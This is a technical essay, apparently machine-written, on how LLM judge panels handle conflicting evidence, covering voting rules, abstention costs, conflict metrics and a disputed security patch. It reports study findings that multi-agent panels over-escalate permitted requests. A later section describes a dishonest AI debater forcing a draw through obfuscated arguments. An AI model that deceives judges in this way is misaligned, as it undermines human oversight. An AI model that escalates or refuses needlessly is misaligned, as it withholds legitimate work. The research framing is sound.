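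GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could recognise most of the conflicts they had overridden. They identified both sides in 29 of 44 and 28 of 45 such claims, respectively. When they had correctly taken a side, they reported two-sided evidence only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. Xu set aside the results for the other two judges because those judges recognised only a little over half of the conflicts they had labelled "conflicting".

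This does not prove that the judges were aware of the conflict when they gave the verdict, since the second question drew attention to it. Xu came closer with a further experiment, which had each judge list the evidence for and against a claim, then gave the judge its list and asked for a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side.

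Writing the list first reduced overrides for three of the four judges. For gpt-oss-120b, the override rate fell from 48.3% to 38.9% with no increase in false "conflicting" verdicts. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but the judge also wrongly called 20% of one-sided claims "conflicting", up from 9%. Much of Terra's improvement came from using the label more often, whether or not it applied.

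### What the percentages measure

The judges also took a side on many claims that lacked enough evidence. For the three-judge panel, the rate was 17.1%, close to its 18.7% for conflicting claims. The judges therefore seem to avoid non-directional verdicts in general. One possible explanation, which Xu mentions but does not test, is that training rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

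It is also unclear how many of the labels are right. Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured agreement between annotators at 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that figure covers all four labels together. Two people who reviewed 20 claims for Xu agreed on only 10. One thought three claims should keep a "conflicting" verdict and the other chose two, with no claim in common. A separate reading found that 9 of the 20 had no definite truth value, often because they did not specify a time period. Some of the "overrides" may therefore be reasonable answers, and Xu presents the rates only as departures from the dataset's labels.

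The ranking of the judges is not reliable either. gpt-oss-120b was the worst of the four on the first test but the best on a second, which paired a supporting passage with a refuting one. With the same prompt, its override rate on the first test was 48.3% on one company's servers and 38.8% on another's.

### When one judge sees the conflict and two do not

Complete voting records exist for 27 of the panel's 28 overrides. In 14 of them, all three judges chose the same side, which is expected when judges share blind spots. No voting rule can correct those cases. In the other 13, one judge chose neither side and was outvoted by the other two.

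For example, one claim was that waving the British flag will get you arrested. According to the evidence, it will not, but flag displays can be a public-order matter in Northern Ireland. One judge answered "conflicting" and two answered "refuted", so the panel's verdict was "refuted".

An alternative is to take a side only if no judge answers "conflicting". Xu also tried accepting the majority's verdict only when the judges' average confidence was at least 0.90, and a two-channel test, explained below:

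| Rule | Took a side on a conflicting claim | Labelled a conflicting claim "conflicting" | Judged a one-sided claim correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Take a side only if no judge answers "conflicting" | 10.0% | 89.3% | 67.0% |
| Majority vote with a confidence threshold | 10.7% | 77.3% | 65.0% |
| Two-channel test | 8.7% | 86.0% | 64.0% |

Every rule that prevents overrides also loses correct verdicts on one-sided claims. Confidence is little help in deciding which verdicts to withhold, because it averaged 0.90 for the overrides and 0.93 for correct verdicts.

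Giving every judge a veto becomes impractical as the panel grows. Suppose each judge wrongly answers "conflicting" on 5% of one-sided claims, independently of the others. At least one judge will make this mistake 14% of the time in a panel of three, and 51% of the time in a panel of 14. Requiring four of the 14 to object reduces the 51% to 0.4%, but then the panel misses a real conflict that only three judges have found.

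*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a panel of 14 judges on AI-written feedback for 366 faulty student programs. Individually, most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item worked best, rejecting 30.9% of the invalid feedback while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto suited these judges because they approved too much. The researchers needed human labels to find the right threshold, and the panel still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback.

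### Proposing a verdict and authorising it

Xu argues that a system should treat the judges' verdict as a proposal, and let a separate component decide whether to issue it. The two-channel test is a simple version:

1. The panel proposes a verdict.
2. A separate model breaks the claim into parts and checks the evidence for each. If the evidence for any part is mixed, the system changes a proposed "supported" or "refuted" to "conflicting".
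3. If the proposal still takes a side but the judges' average confidence is below a threshold, the system issues no verdict and passes the case on, for instance to a person.

In principle, the second step catches judges who are confident despite mixed evidence, and the third catches hesitant ones. With a threshold of 0.85, the two-channel test took a side on about 28% of the claims and was wrong in 20.0% of those cases. The confidence threshold alone took a side nearly as often and was wrong in 20.7%, a difference well within the sampling error. At one setting where both methods took a side on exactly the same share of claims, the two-channel test did slightly worse.

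The extra model flagged only 13 of the 28 overrides and raised false alarms on 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. One false alarm was on the claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence strongly supported the claim, but the model judged the evidence on a minor detail to be mixed. Still, combining the model's findings with confidence was clearly better than confidence alone at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be overrides, though Xu found no threshold that reliably turned this into fewer errors.

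Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use a different rule for when a system can act on a verdict. Three models debate a multiple-choice question, and each gives a probability for every answer. The system averages these probabilities and keeps every answer above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off beforehand, using questions with known answers, so that the answers it keeps include the right one at least 95% of the time. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person receives the list, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

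In tests, 586 debates ended with all the models agreeing on a wrong answer. The system withheld 81.9% of these from automatic action, so about 106 still got through. Simple probability thresholds did about as well. The main advantage of the more elaborate method is its 95% guarantee, but this applies only to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that acts as soon as one answer remains. The guarantee also applies to the questions as a whole, so the answers the system acts on could be wrong more than 5% of the time.

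### Measuring whether a written report hides a conflict

Many systems return prose without a verdict label. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how far a written report ignores conflicts among its sources. A language model splits the report into individual claims and compares each one with each source separately, marking the source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The measure has two versions, and lower is better for both:

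- The *count* is the share of claims that at least one source supports and at least one contradicts.
- The *ratio* is the number of contradicting sources divided by the number of supporting and contradicting sources, averaged over all the claims.

Suppose the summary is "An attacker can control the input. The length check can be bypassed. The patch is exploitable." and the sources are the three critics' reports. Every claim has at least one supporter and one opponent, so the count is 3/3 = 1. One of the three critics contradicts the first claim, one contradicts the second, and two contradict the third, so the ratio is (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.44. The sentence-by-sentence check described earlier could give the summary a perfect score.

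The method identifies conflicts well. On 2,293 test examples, Gemini-3.5-Flash was right about whether a claim had conflicting evidence 93.5% of the time. But the method can miss a false conjunction, because it rewards hedged sentences by counting a source as support for a claim even when the source supports only part of that claim. B's report supports half of "an attacker can control the input and bypass the length check", and C's report supports the other half, so both could count as supporting a joint claim that both reject. A stricter version without this rule was about as accurate on 100 examples and seems safer for a panel.

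Liu and colleagues also had models write reports on 100 topics from conflicting web pages. With an ordinary prompt, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports conflicted with at least one source and were supported by another. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and note conflicts reduced this only to 50.2%, and with Qwen3-32B they raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. This may be partly because of how conflict is measured. If the program splits "A reports an open input path, but C reports a closed one" into two claims, each gives only one side and counts as conflicted, even though the original sentence is fair. A low score is therefore a poor target for reports that carefully attribute their claims.

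The measure was more useful as feedback. On a test of common misconceptions, telling Gemini-3.1-flash-lite which claims were in conflict and asking it to answer again raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%. A prompt that only asked for care with the evidence reached 86.8%. Three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points from the feedback. The feedback can also make an answer worse, because the measure gives all sources equal weight. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, but changed its answer because several retrieved pages said otherwise.

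### The cost of leaving a question open

A system that often declines to answer is not much use, even if it is rarely wrong. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) expresses the trade-off in a simple formula. If a wrong decision costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and an abstention costs c, the average loss is

P(wrong) + c × P(abstain).

In Xu's sample, letting any judge block a verdict led to 15 fewer wrong verdicts and 26 more abstentions than majority voting, if every non-directional verdict counts as an abstention. The veto is therefore worthwhile if an abstention is less than 15/26 (about 58%) as bad as a wrong verdict.

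However, conflicting claims made up more than half of that sample, compared with 6–8% of AVeriTeC as a whole. Among 1,000 claims in the same proportions as AVeriTeC's test set, 63 would be conflicting and 875 one-sided. If the same error rates applied, the veto would prevent about 5 overrides and lose about 96 correct verdicts. The veto makes sense only where conflicts are common, or where overriding one does serious harm. Disputed patches may well meet both conditions, but a team should count its own conflicts before adopting the rule.

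Dividing a decision among specialists can also make a system too cautious. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight models on 2,400 requests based on aviation accidents, emergencies and similar incidents. Each model had to comply, refuse or escalate to a higher authority. When the right choice was to comply or refuse, a single agent escalated 3.8% of the time on average. When three specialists examined policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight before a final agent decided, that rate rose to 28.3%, and overall accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. A lone specialist could strongly influence the decision.

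The researchers caution against applying the result to every panel, because all three specialists had the job of looking for reasons not to comply. But it applies fairly directly to critics who only look for faults. The models were also old, and the strongest was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some disputes can be escalated to another model instead of a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) selects which judge model to trust for each case, which reduces cost while guaranteeing a chosen level of agreement with human judgements. A stronger judge helps less if it shares the first judge's blind spots, and for code, running a test may be cheaper than using a stronger judge or a person.

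### A debater that would rather have a draw

If a debate can end unresolved, a debater that expects to lose has a reason to confuse the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A debater with a 20% chance of winning can expect 0.2 from arguing clearly, but 0.5 from making the question look impossible to settle. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* notes that a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is too hard to find.

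*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that does not allow a draw. The debater making the case (the prover) has to show that one of the opponent's probability estimates is wrong in a particular direction, and loses if neither side can find a flaw. For a code change, the author would have to supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if the reviewer is unsure about each test. An author gains nothing by writing code so tangled that nobody can tell whether it works.

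However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments that small errors in the probabilities could overturn. The safety case sketch treats these rejections as safe, because the system does not assert anything false, but notes that the protocol would not be very useful if they were common.

Putting the burden of proof on the author also lets a hostile critic block any patch by raising vague doubts. A system can limit this by accepting an objection as grounds for "conflicting" only if the critic names a claim and a test that could settle it. "Packets with a negative length get past the check" would qualify, but "the input handling looks risky" would not. This rule will sometimes exclude a sound suspicion that nobody yet knows how to test, so a person should still see the excluded objections.

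### Holding the patch

None of the three critics of the patch would answer "conflicting", because A is sure it is exploitable and B and C are sure it is not. If the system counts a conflict only when an individual judge reports one, it will find none and accept the majority's "not exploitable". Xu's judges all read the same two-sided evidence, whereas here the conflict is between the critics. The system has to count opposing answers as a conflict, or give all three reports to a final judge with clear instructions on when to answer "conflicting". When debaters are assigned sides, the system should base this decision on the evidence alone.

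The verdicts on the patch would then be:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An attacker can control the input | conflicting |
| The length check can be bypassed | conflicting |
| The patch is exploitable | conflicting |
| At least one of the two safeguards has failed | supported by all three critics |
| The patch leaks memory, which no critic examined | not enough evidence |

The team can hold the patch without changing any of these verdicts, because that decision depends only on the risk of an exploit and the downsides of waiting.

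Holding the patch can be risky too. If it closes a hole that attackers are already using, users stay exposed until it is released. The team might then release it at once but accept input only from trusted machines until somebody has tested the length check. It could also hold only the disputed part and merge the changes that do not touch the input path or the length check. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, counts an agent as abstaining if it blocks the problematic step but completes the safe ones.

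A hold also needs a named person, a test and a deadline, or the dispute may never end. The system should record the decision to hold separately from the verdict. Otherwise, another program that later reads "held for security reasons" might treat it as evidence that the patch was exploitable, which only A claimed.
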